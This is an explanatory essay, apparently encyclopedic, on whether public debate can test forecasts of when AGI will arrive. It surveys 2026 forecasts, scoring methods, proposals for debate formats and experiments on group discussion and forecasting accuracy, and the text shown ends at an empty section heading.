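# Public debate as a test of AI timeline forecasts

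## What a timeline forecast claims and why it is hard to test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published estimates of when it will arrive, which as of 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century. No recognised authority can settle the disagreement. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that all five groups of forecasters it covered had shortened their estimates in recent years, and it rated none of the forecasts as especially reliable. Some people have therefore proposed that forecasters who disagree should argue in public, with a moderator and perhaps a judge to decide who made the better case. What such a debate could show depends on what a timeline forecast claims.

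### Probabilities over dates

A timeline forecast gives the probability that a stated level of AI will arrive by each of several dates. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, forecast when an AI would be able to take over software engineering at a leading AI company. He gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that such an AI never arrives. His median, the date by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not, must fall before January 2030.

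Newspapers and critics tend to reduce a forecast to one year, but a forecast's most likely year can differ from its median. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. Something close to this happened with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later, though the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

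Because of the long tail of late dates, new evidence can leave forecasters less certain than before. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project noted that a year of evidence for slower progress could have this effect on its own forecasters, because the probability would then spread over more years.

A forecast also needs an event that someone can check. Operationalisation means turning a vague claim into a question that observable facts can answer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* attempts to restate that prediction so that events could prove it true or false. It also expresses a wish that Anthropic had made intermediate predictions, which could be checked sooner.

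Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, has gone further with its question on "weakly general AI". The AI must pass a Turing test, get at least 90% on a set of language puzzles that require common sense, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Anyone can check most of these criteria, but checkable questions usually measure general ability imperfectly, and a system might meet all four criteria and still be unable to do most office jobs.

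Even a list like this needs interpretation when a forecast question is resolved, meaning that someone rules on how it came out under rules fixed in advance. The Turing-test clause refers to the standard of a particular prize, and Metaculus's administrators read it as an adversarial test before reasonably well-informed judges. A laxer reading could have made the date earlier without any change in the technology.

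### The spread of forecasts in 2026

The latest date in wide circulation comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panelists agree that it exists.

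The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of AI milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Later still is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group treats this as its definition of AGI.

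METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In November 2026, five days after METR's report came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but thought the move was too large. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

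| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, by panel majority | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |
| Superforecasters, same survey | April–May 2026 | AGI, by panel majority | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus members | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
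| Metaculus members | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, quoted in thezvi | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

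The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of questions on AGI (Metaculus, July 2026). The expert panel's 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. A forecaster who gave exactly the panel's median answers would reach an overall 50% chance of AGI when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). This happens around 2057, halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures.

### Differences of definition and differences of belief

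Some of these gaps come from differences in definition. Forecasts on the two Metaculus questions are four years apart, and the obvious explanation is that "first general AI system" is the more demanding milestone. Lifland's own medians for two milestones differ by about three years. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median for TED-AI as January 2035, as of January 2026. The April update moved it about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2033. His median for Automated Coder was then mid-2030.

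The choice of milestone can change which of two people expects faster progress. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported a shorter timeline than Lifland's to the Automated Coder but a longer one to TED-AI. Two debaters who agreed only on the phrase "short timelines", without naming a milestone, could take an hour to discover such a difference.

Differences in definition do not explain the gap between the expert panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. TED-AI requires more skill than the institute's AGI, because it must match top experts, while the institute's AGI must only beat the 90th percentile. Yet the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. Other terms of the institute's definition do push the panel's date later: the system must be on sale, its cost must stay under a ceiling, and a majority of panelists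 must agree that it qualifies. The panel also answered six months before the METR report and, unlike the AI Futures Project, did not assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Together, these differences might account for several years, but hardly for a gap of more than twenty.

People's beliefs are clearer when they all answer the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the general public. Yet the three groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026, with median forecasts between 3 and 4 hours for the longest tasks an AI would complete at that success rate. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for one new model. People who disagree by nine years about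 the eight-hour milestone can therefore make almost the same prediction for the coming months, and if it comes true, an observer learns very little about who is right.

Much of the disagreement in belief is about how well test results predict performance on ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that real research work is messier than benchmark tasks and that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in it. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

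Naam's findings and METR's could both be true. METR measured a speed-up on well-specified tests at Anthropic, while Naam looked at everyday work at other companies. He notes that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders cannot easily check whether both findings hold, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish called that material proprietary and said it could have helped competitors.

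Forecasters also disagree about the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability that would follow if AI systems automated AI research. In *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Hastings-Woodhouse traces this dispute to the question of how much automated researchers could improve algorithms while computing power and data stayed fixed. If the large advances of the past needed ever more hardware, automated researchers would soon run short of machines to test their ideas on. Forecasters call such a question a crux because its answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute.

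### Why waiting for the date is a poor test

The simplest way to settle a forecast is to wait. Suppose A gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and B gives it 5%, and they agree on what counts as AGI and who will judge whether it has arrived.

Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters minimise their expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose A gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline and B gives it 5%. If AGI has not arrived by then, A scores 0.50² = 0.25 and B scores 0.05² = 0.0025. If it has, A again scores 0.25 and B scores 0.95² = 0.9025. These scores do not measure how far a listener should now shift towards A or B.

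The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable one view made the observed result than its rival did. B gave non-arrival 95% and A gave it 50%, so non-arrival favours B by only 0.95/0.50, or 1.9 to 1. After more than a year of waiting, a listener who trusted both equally beforehand should put about 66% (1.9/2.9) on B having the better view, which still leaves A about one chance in three. Arrival would favour A by 0.50/0.05, or 10 to 1, and raise the listener's trust in A to about 91%.

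The strong result is also the less likely one. The listener who trusts A and B equally should put the probability of arrival at 27.5%, the average of 50% and 5%, which leaves a nearly three-in-four chance of the weak result. It would take four independent results of that strength to favour B by more than 10 to 1, and one way to look for them is to score several questions together.

Waiting longer gives a stronger test. If A gives AGI an 85% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 and B gives it 15%, its absence then would favour B by 0.85/0.15, or 5.7 to 1, but that result is six years away. The years around 2030 may be unusually informative. Hastings-Woodhouse reports a common view that companies cannot sustain the present growth in computing power much beyond 2030, so if AGI has not arrived by then, its yearly chance of arriving would start to fall.

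The wait may also end without a result. Since August 2026, the AI Futures forecasts have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it, a missed date no longer counts against the forecast, and the parties must settle whether the slowdown was large enough to void it. Because this test is so slow and lopsided, people have reason to look for an earlier one, and a public debate is one candidate.

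### The forecast, the argument and the forecaster

A debate held before the forecast date cannot show whether the forecast was right. It might still test the argument behind the forecast, or help an audience judge the person who made it. A careful argument might still lead to a date that turns out wrong, and AGI might arrive in 2028, as the winning side predicted, but by a route that none of them had described.

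Readers can check the reasoning behind a forecast long before the forecast date. In its August update, the AI Futures Project set out a simple model of when the Automated Coder will arrive. The model is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. On these estimates, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

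An opponent might object that present uplift is much lower than 2. One METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these numbers were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. With 1.2 in place of 2, the quantity must grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes 6.6 doublings, or 33 months, and delays the date by a year to the spring of 2029. A short debate could show that someone who expects AGI around 2050 gains little from winning this point and would do better to challenge the assumption of steady doubling, or the step from automated coding to all other cognitive work.

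Judging a forecaster takes much more than judging a forecast, and public argument tends to conflate the two. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records Kokotajlo's median as 2028 in April 2025, around 2030 in November 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. When the November figure circulated, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took it, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, as proof that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that the scenario's critics had been right all along. But a 2030 median still leaves real probability on 2027, and a year later the same forecasters had returned to 2027 in their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Marcus's separate complaint, that the reasoning in *AI 2027* was thin, could be sound whatever the date turned out to be.

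Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, so a revision alone proves little either way. How much the evidence surprised the forecaster is more informative. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had given only about 4% to an acceleration of the kind seen in 2026, which would give him a Brier score of 0.92 on that question. He had been too cautious, even though he was the most aggressive member of the group. But this one miss is weak evidence about his skill, since events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 4% still happen one time in twenty-five.

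## The proposals for public debate and the arguments over them

Several people have proposed that those who disagree about AI should debate in public now instead of waiting for events. Most of the people making these proposals worry about the dangers of AI, and they include timelines as one topic among several.

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, has tried two formats. At the end of 2022 it invited researchers from AI companies and safety organisations to discuss, in writing, how hard it will be to make advanced AI do what people intend. According to Miotti's *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* (2023), the aim was to bring out disagreements, find the points on which they depended and make the debates public where possible. Each discussion ran for about two hours in a private Slack channel, with a moderator when Conjecture could find one. Participants could correct the transcript, cut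 passages or veto publication. After four discussions Conjecture paused the project, which had taken a lot of time and met resistance from employers who did not want their staff to publish.

Conjecture later made a standing offer to debate AI risk and progress with people who wrote in, preferably live on YouTube or Twitch. It gave priority to people with more reach or prominence. Only one of its six suggested topics, how far away "existentially dangerous" AI systems are, was about dates.

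*There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It proposes a slower format, the adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree carry out a joint study and agree beforehand on what would count as evidence. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term. The post calls for a leading researcher on AI risk to write one with someone who thinks the risk is small, and names two ways it could fail. The parties might set out to prove each other wrong, or they might rely so heavily on thought experiments that no observation could settle the disagreement. In Kahneman's own example, the parties had experiments to draw on and still went eight years without agreeing.

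The Forum also holds debate weeks. The organiser, Toby Tremlett, puts a statement on a banner at the top of the site. Readers mark on a slider how far they agree and argue about the statement in a thread. Soon after *AI 2027* came out in 2025, he considered a debate week on the statement that AGI by 2028 is more likely than not, but ran a quick poll instead because he thought the slider was not ideal for mapping out a forecast. Another Forum member, who thought a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 was far too high, wanted a debate week or an essay competition on whether near-term AGI is likely.

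The idea came up again in January 2026, when Tremlett asked readers for suggestions in *Propose a debate topic* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the statement "EAs aren't giving enough weight to longer AI timelines" ("EAs" are members of the effective altruism movement). Readers gave it 36 points, which tied it for first place. In the ballot that followed, Tremlett's *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)* (2026), it received 20 points, while the leading topic received 59. The organisers then vetoed the two most popular topics and chose the third for the debate week in March 2026. That topic was whether a future in which AI goes well for humans would also go well for other sentient beings.

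Other organisers have held events without asking for a vote. IJCAI's *How far are we away from Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) announced that four researchers would debate timelines, definitions and milestones at an academic conference in Montreal that August. The podcast host Liv Boeree and the writer Nathan Young have each tried new formats, and both recruited Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project as a debater.

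### What supporters expect from a debate

People who share a forecast rarely look hard for its weak points. Conjecture argued that debate tests ideas and filters out the weaker ones, and that readers who comment on a published exchange speed up this process by pointing out mistakes. An opponent of Kokotajlo's forecast has much more reason to question his estimate of current coding uplift than a colleague who shares his date.

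The main theory of why opponents might help comes from *Why do humans reason?* (2011), by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. They argue that human reasoning evolved for argument, both to find reasons that will persuade others and to judge the reasons others offer. If so, a person making a case will look mainly for support for what he already believes and will settle for weak support when nobody objects, but he will be far more demanding when someone else argues for a conclusion he dislikes. In a discussion between opponents, each side therefore builds its own case and checks the other's. Someone who thinks alone has no such check. Neither does a group whose members already agree, and such a group often ends up more extreme than it began.

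Mercier and Sperber's theory also implies limits to what debate can do. Much of its best evidence comes from logic puzzles, which small groups solve far more often than individuals do. In such a puzzle, one person who sees the answer can demonstrate it to the rest, and everyone wants to get it right. Nobody can demonstrate the date of AGI, and debaters in front of an audience may care more about winning than about being right. Listeners then have to check the arguments. They have less to defend than the debaters, but few of them can judge whether the effect of AI on coding speed will keep doubling every five months. Critics have disputed the evolutionary part of the theory, but the case for debate depends only on the claim that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own.

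Debate might also make people accountable for what they have said. In its account of the 2022 discussions, Conjecture called public statements "micro-predictions" and argued that people who talk only in private take inconsistent positions over time, intentionally or not. Someone who debates in public has to stay consistent or change position openly.

Public debate can test a timeline forecast only if the debater gives a probability, a date and a milestone. It can also discourage honest revision. A forecaster who expects a reaction like the one Marcus had when Kokotajlo moved his median later has a reason to keep defending an old estimate after the evidence has changed.

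Supporters also hope that listeners will learn where the two sides disagree. The outsider to the field who wrote the adversarial-collaboration post could not tell exactly where people disagreed about AI risk or by how much. In the thread *Countering democratic backsliding is now a more urgent issue*, a Forum member similarly argued that debate helps diagnose a movement's disagreements because debaters have to define their assumptions and defend their priorities.

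Young's *Debate experiments* describes trials that offer a small test of that claim. He found that his first two debates took a long time to reach the substance. One was between Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. The other was between Dean Ball and Weil, who both recalled that they had not really understood each other's positions when they arrived. A debate can evidently reveal such a misunderstanding, but the audience may have to sit through most of the event first.

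### Skill, audiences and what a win is worth

One reader of Conjecture's standing offer rejected the claim that debates spread truth. The commenter argued that debates very rarely converge on the truth, because many points that sound good in a debate fail under careful analysis and the pressure to please an audience works against the search for truth. Conjecture's preference for people with more reach makes this problem worse, because a large following is better evidence of skill with audiences than of skill at forecasting.

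Some organisers have responded by changing the format. Boeree ran what she called an "anti-debate" on AI policy between Kokotajlo and Ball. After a conventional exchange, each had to state the other's view in its strongest form, criticise his own arguments and look for common ground. Boeree asked viewers which debater they had found more compelling and what they thought of the format. Answers to the first question measure persuasion, so they cannot show whether the new rules made debating skill matter less. Young tried to lower the debaters' status by staging debates as a royal court, with a king or queen presiding.

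The harm that debating skill can do depends on how strongly winning correlates with being right. Suppose a listener gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by some date, and 30% is the right figure on the evidence available before the debate. Two people then debate the question, and each is equally likely to win. The listener moves to 50% if the debater who expects AGI by that date wins, and to 10% if the opponent wins. Without the debate, the listener's expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

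Suppose first that winning predicts the truth well enough to justify these moves, so that AGI arrives on time in 50% of cases when the early side wins and 10% when the late side wins. The expected score is 0.25 after a win for the early side and 0.09 after a win for the late side. These average 0.17, so the debate has helped.

If winning reflects only skill, the chance of AGI remains 30% whoever wins. A listener who moves to 50% scores 0.5² = 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives, and one who moves to 10% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. Staying at 30% would give a better (lower) expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

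Real debates probably fall somewhere between these cases. An early win might justify raising the probability by *d*, and a late win lowering it by the same amount. A listener who moves by 0.2 would then have an expected score of 0.25 − 0.4*d*. This equals the original 0.21 when *d* is 0.1, so the listener gains only if the result justifies more than half of the move. That requires the early side to win more than two-thirds of the debates in which AGI arrives on time, and fewer than 43% of those in which it does not. To justify the whole move, the early side must win 83% of the first group and 36% of the second.

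Listeners can reduce the risk by changing their forecasts less. If the result justifies a change of only 5 percentage points, someone who changes their forecast by 20 points has an expected score of 0.23, which is worse than before the debate. Someone who changes it by 5 points has an expected score of 0.2075, which is very slightly better than before. Listeners can also ignore who won and weigh each argument separately, and they might then learn something even if the verdict is worthless. The case for announcing a winner is therefore much weaker than the case for holding the debate, unless studies of judges and audiences show that the better-supported side usually wins.

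### Two sides for a question with many answers

A debate motion that sets short timelines against long ones leaves no side for someone whose forecast spreads its probability over decades. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* observes that discussions usually draw the same contrast. In the Forum thread, he argued that people should hold a probability distribution with some chance of short, medium and long timelines, and plan for all of them.

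The Forum's 2025 poll asked voters to mark on a slider how far they agreed that AGI by 2028 was more likely than not. One voter put the chance at perhaps 40% and noted that the logical answer was complete disagreement, but chose weak disagreement because 40% is close to 50%. Other voters agreed with the statement partly because they thought the linked Metaculus criteria were easy to meet. Readers could not tell from the slider whether a mark expressed a probability, a degree of confidence or an opinion about the definition.

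In a well-known debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. LeCun gave about the same range for human-level AI, though he expected it to come from a different line of research. Mitchell expected no dangerous AI in the foreseeable future and did not say how many years that was. LeCun's timeline was closer to his opponents' than to his partner's, so a vote for either side revealed almost nothing about the voter's view of timelines.

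Giving two speakers equal time can also create false balance, the impression that two views have equal support when they do not. This objection is weaker for timelines than for a settled scientific question, because informed forecasters disagree by decades. The greater danger is that two speakers leave out most of the range of forecasts. If one speaker expects AGI in 2028 and the other thinks it will never come, neither represents the expert panel's median of 2050.

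One reader of the adversarial-collaboration post doubted that the organisers would find a sceptic who cared enough to take part and could represent the opposing position well. Another thought that nobody could speak for sceptics as different as LeCun and Marcus, and suggested that other people use the sceptics' published work to compile a map of the arguments, the replies and the replies to those replies. Sceptics would not have to agree to take part or be good at debating, but nobody could press them when they avoided a question.

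Organisers must also decide how precisely to word the motion. In the discussion under Tremlett's *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (2026), forum member EdoArad preferred loose wording because it lets people discuss the version that matters most to them, but accepted that it makes it harder to understand one another and to interpret the slider. Tremlett partly agreed, but gave "What is AGI" as an example of an ambiguity that takes up a lot of time and matters little for deciding what to do.

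That advice suits a debate about values or priorities but not one about dates, because the choice of milestone alone can move one forecaster's median by three years. The debaters could agree on a milestone in writing beforehand to keep that choice from taking over the event.

### Reasons that people will not publish

Some of the people best placed to observe AI progress will not explain their forecasts in public. After one of the 2022 discussions, OpenAI strongly recommended that its researcher not publish, and Conjecture withheld the transcript. Anthropic staff said their company was strict about public communications, and they did not take part. Conjecture had tried to address such concerns by letting participants remove infohazards, which are pieces of information that could do harm if they spread and, in this field, are often ideas that might help others build more capable AI.

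One commenter doubted this motive and thought nervous lawyers or personnel departments were a more likely explanation than the risk of giving dangerous hints about capabilities. Conjecture's account did not apply equally to every company. The DeepMind researcher whose discussion was still unpublished replied that DeepMind had not discouraged him from speaking about AI risk. He said the discussion was delayed because Conjecture had not yet cleaned up the transcript.

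Withholding reasons distorts a debate, whatever the motive. A speaker with strong confidential evidence must either make a weaker case than the evidence supports or ask the audience for trust. Anthropic's redactions to the METR report put outside readers in much the same position as that audience. Insiders could partly remedy this by publishing their probabilities without the reasons behind them. Listeners could then score the forecasts against events, although they could not check the arguments.

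Another worry is that a convincing case for short timelines could itself speed up AI. A Forum member who writes as titotal pointed out that investors who believe the timelines but not the dangers may put more money into AI. On the other side, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI for a general audience, said that most of the wider world does not know the arguments for short timelines. A debate that informs the public also informs investors. But AI companies already advertise short timelines, as Anthropic did with its prediction for early 2027, so one more debate is unlikely to change investment much.

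### Whether the date matters for action

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that people spend too much time on AI timelines. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that the risk of catastrophe had been too high and too close for at least two years. She thinks a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to pursue. She had seen people abandon projects that might have reached their peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster and worse ones. David Manheim agreed with her on policy, arguing that a society facing 90% unemployment or an existential risk needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven.

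Her critics answered with decisions that do depend on the date. A member who writes as tlevin listed several:

- whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI;
- whether the people who make them will remember what anyone said in 2025;
- when philanthropists should spend their money;
- whether the most powerful systems will resemble today's closely enough for present safety research to apply.

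Another member, calebp, argued that even people campaigning for a pause must know how soon to expect warning signs and how fast to spend their resources. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives examples of work that is worth much less if AGI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045: outreach to school and college students, and support for candidates in state elections, who need years to reach more influential posts.

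Most of these examples involve gaps of several years or more, though Manheim's involves a gap of two. Elmore's objection is therefore strong against a debate between AGI forecasts of 2028 and 2030, but weak against one between 2028 and 2050. A small gap can still matter when a fixed date falls inside it. A member writing as OscarD noted that people who specialise in party politics should care a good deal about whether transformative AI arrives before January 2029, when the next US presidential term begins.

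Elmore also doubted that forecasts persuade people. She told tlevin that timelines create panic and make it easy for listeners to quibble with the dates instead of facing the evidence. A debate about timelines could go wrong in this way. According to tlevin, specific forecasts could also help people who vaguely feel that AI is inevitable and that nothing can be done.

With his motion, Ord tried to shift the debate from the date to its consequences. Dylan Richardson objected that the wording would pull people back into arguing about timelines, and proposed debating whether long timelines call for significantly different approaches from short ones. Ord replied that even if the community's median forecast is right, the community does too little work aimed at the half of cases in which AI arrives later. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the community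 does enough of this work, and the date AI actually arrives wouldn't settle their disagreement.

In another reply to Elmore, Forum member Matrice Jacobine passed on the blogger nostalgebraist's complaint that many timeline models depend on a few large assumptions, such as the possibility of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Refining the smaller estimates then barely changes the date. If that is right, two forecasters debating their dates, which are twenty years apart, would do better to argue about one of those assumptions than to defend their medians, and to say beforehand how far each would move their date if the assumption failed.

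## Experiments on whether discussion makes forecasters more accurate

Experiments can partly show whether an argument of this kind would make either forecaster more accurate. Psychologists have asked people to estimate a quantity or the probability of an event, let them talk or see one another's answers, and then asked them again. Because the researchers knew the right answers or soon learned them, they could score both rounds. Their results seem to conflict, partly because discussion can make each person more accurate but their average answer less accurate.

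### Why averaging works

A group's average answer is usually more accurate than its typical member's. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) explains that members who are too optimistic offset those who are too pessimistic, and that the benefit depends on how much the members know and how independent they are.

Suppose an event will happen in 10 years, and four forecasters predict 4, 8, 13 and 17 years. Their individual errors average 4.5 years, but the average of their answers is 10.5, which is wrong by only half a year. Now suppose the forecaster who said 17 sounds the most confident, and the other three each move halfway towards him. The answers become 10.5, 12.5, 15 and 17. The average individual error falls to 3.75 years, but the average answer is now 13.75, which is also wrong by 3.75 years because all four answers are too late. An outsider might trust the new answers more, since they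 span 6.5 years instead of 13, yet the true date now lies outside their range.

If forecasters have no common bias, the average of *n* forecasts has a typical error of *σ*√(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*), where *σ* is each forecaster's typical error and *ρ* is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. If *σ* is 10 years and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging four forecasts reduces the typical error to 5 years, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1 year. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging four reduces it to 7.9 years and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 7.1 years, about the same as averaging two forecasts with uncorrelated errors.

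Discussion can also remove errors that averaging cannot. If all four forecasters had overlooked the same obstacle, their forecasts would all tend to be too early, and adding more forecasters who had overlooked it would not help. One person who mentioned the obstacle could correct the whole group. Whether discussion helps therefore depends on how much the forecasters share information and how much they copy each other.

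### Seeing other people's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 people factual questions with numerical answers. Some participants saw the others' estimates, or the average of them, and could revise their own over several rounds. A control group saw nothing of the others' estimates. When participants saw this information, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's average became no more accurate. The true value tended to end up near the edge of the range of estimates, and participants became more confident without good reason. The four forecasters in the example went wrong in the same way.

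Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that the effect of social influence on a group's accuracy depends on who can influence whom. They asked participants to estimate quantities such as the number of calories in a food, and randomly assigned them to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group. Everyone had equal influence in the decentralised networks, while one person's answer reached many others in the centralised networks. The group's estimate reliably became more accurate in the decentralised networks, even though individual estimates became more alike. In the centralised networks, the group's estimate was more likely to get worse.

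Equal influence does not improve an average by itself. If all four forecasters in the example moved halfway towards their average of 10.5, the average would stay at 10.5. But suppose the one who said 8, the closest to the truth, knows the subject well enough to keep that answer while the others move. The answers become 7.25, 8, 11.75 and 13.75, and the average falls to about 10.2. A decentralised group therefore gains when its better-informed members change their answers less than the rest. In a centralised group, the average moves towards the answer of the person in the middle, whether or not that person knows more. In *New findings refute groupthink, proving that wisdom of crowds can prevail* (2017), Centola therefore recommended that people argue for their views with one another and warned against letting opinion leaders dominate.

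Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) later qualified this result in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants in all and found that the shape of the network matters only in combination with the spread of the first estimates. Suppose the truth is 10 and four people say 8, 9, 11 and 60. Their average is 22, so a group that followed any one of the first three would do better than a group that averaged. Forecasts of AGI have a similar long tail, and a panel that averaged its members' dates could let one very late date dominate. Taking the median, which is 10 in this example, avoids the problem without anyone deferring to a leader.

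### Talking in small groups

Participants in the Lorenz experiment saw numbers but heard no reasons, whereas *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people could talk to each other. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 audience members wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

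The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. Averaging the agreed answers of just four groups gave an error 49.2% smaller than averaging all 1,400 first answers. Individuals' revised answers also had 31% less error than their first ones. A second chance to think explains very little of this improvement, because on the questions that nobody had discussed, averaging the revised answers instead of the first ones reduced the error by less than 3%.

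No single conversation produced the large gain. One group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's first answers, and two groups' answers were no better than ten people's first answers. Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but moved the groups' answers further apart. Because the groups had not heard one another, their remaining errors could still offset each other when the researchers averaged their answers. A public debate on AI timelines resembles one of these groups, and a listener who attends only one debate cannot average its result with those of others.

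A later experiment in text chatrooms produced more favourable results for a single conversation. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, put 500 people in groups of four and found that a group's agreed answer had 39% less error than the average of its members' first answers (0.72 against 1.18 on a normalised scale). The transcripts showed that some groups pooled their numbers, while others set their first guesses aside and broke the problem into parts, reasoning for example that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building with 3.5 metres to a storey. Groups that relied more on breaking the problem into parts tended to make smaller errors, although the correlation was weak (−0.20).

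The researchers then tested whether the method caused the improvement by telling some of 60 new groups to break the problem down and others to combine their first estimates. The groups that broke it down were more accurate. In a further study with 160 people, breaking the problem down had this advantage when groups did it together but not when individuals did it alone.

These results favour debating the parts of a forecast over debating medians. The AI Futures Project's model of the Automated Coder already has suitable parts: current coding uplift, its doubling time and the uplift required. But while people can estimate the height of a storey from experience, nobody has seen coding uplift double steadily until it reaches 20. A group could therefore break the problem down correctly and still lack a good estimate of the part that matters most.

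### Teams in a forecasting tournament

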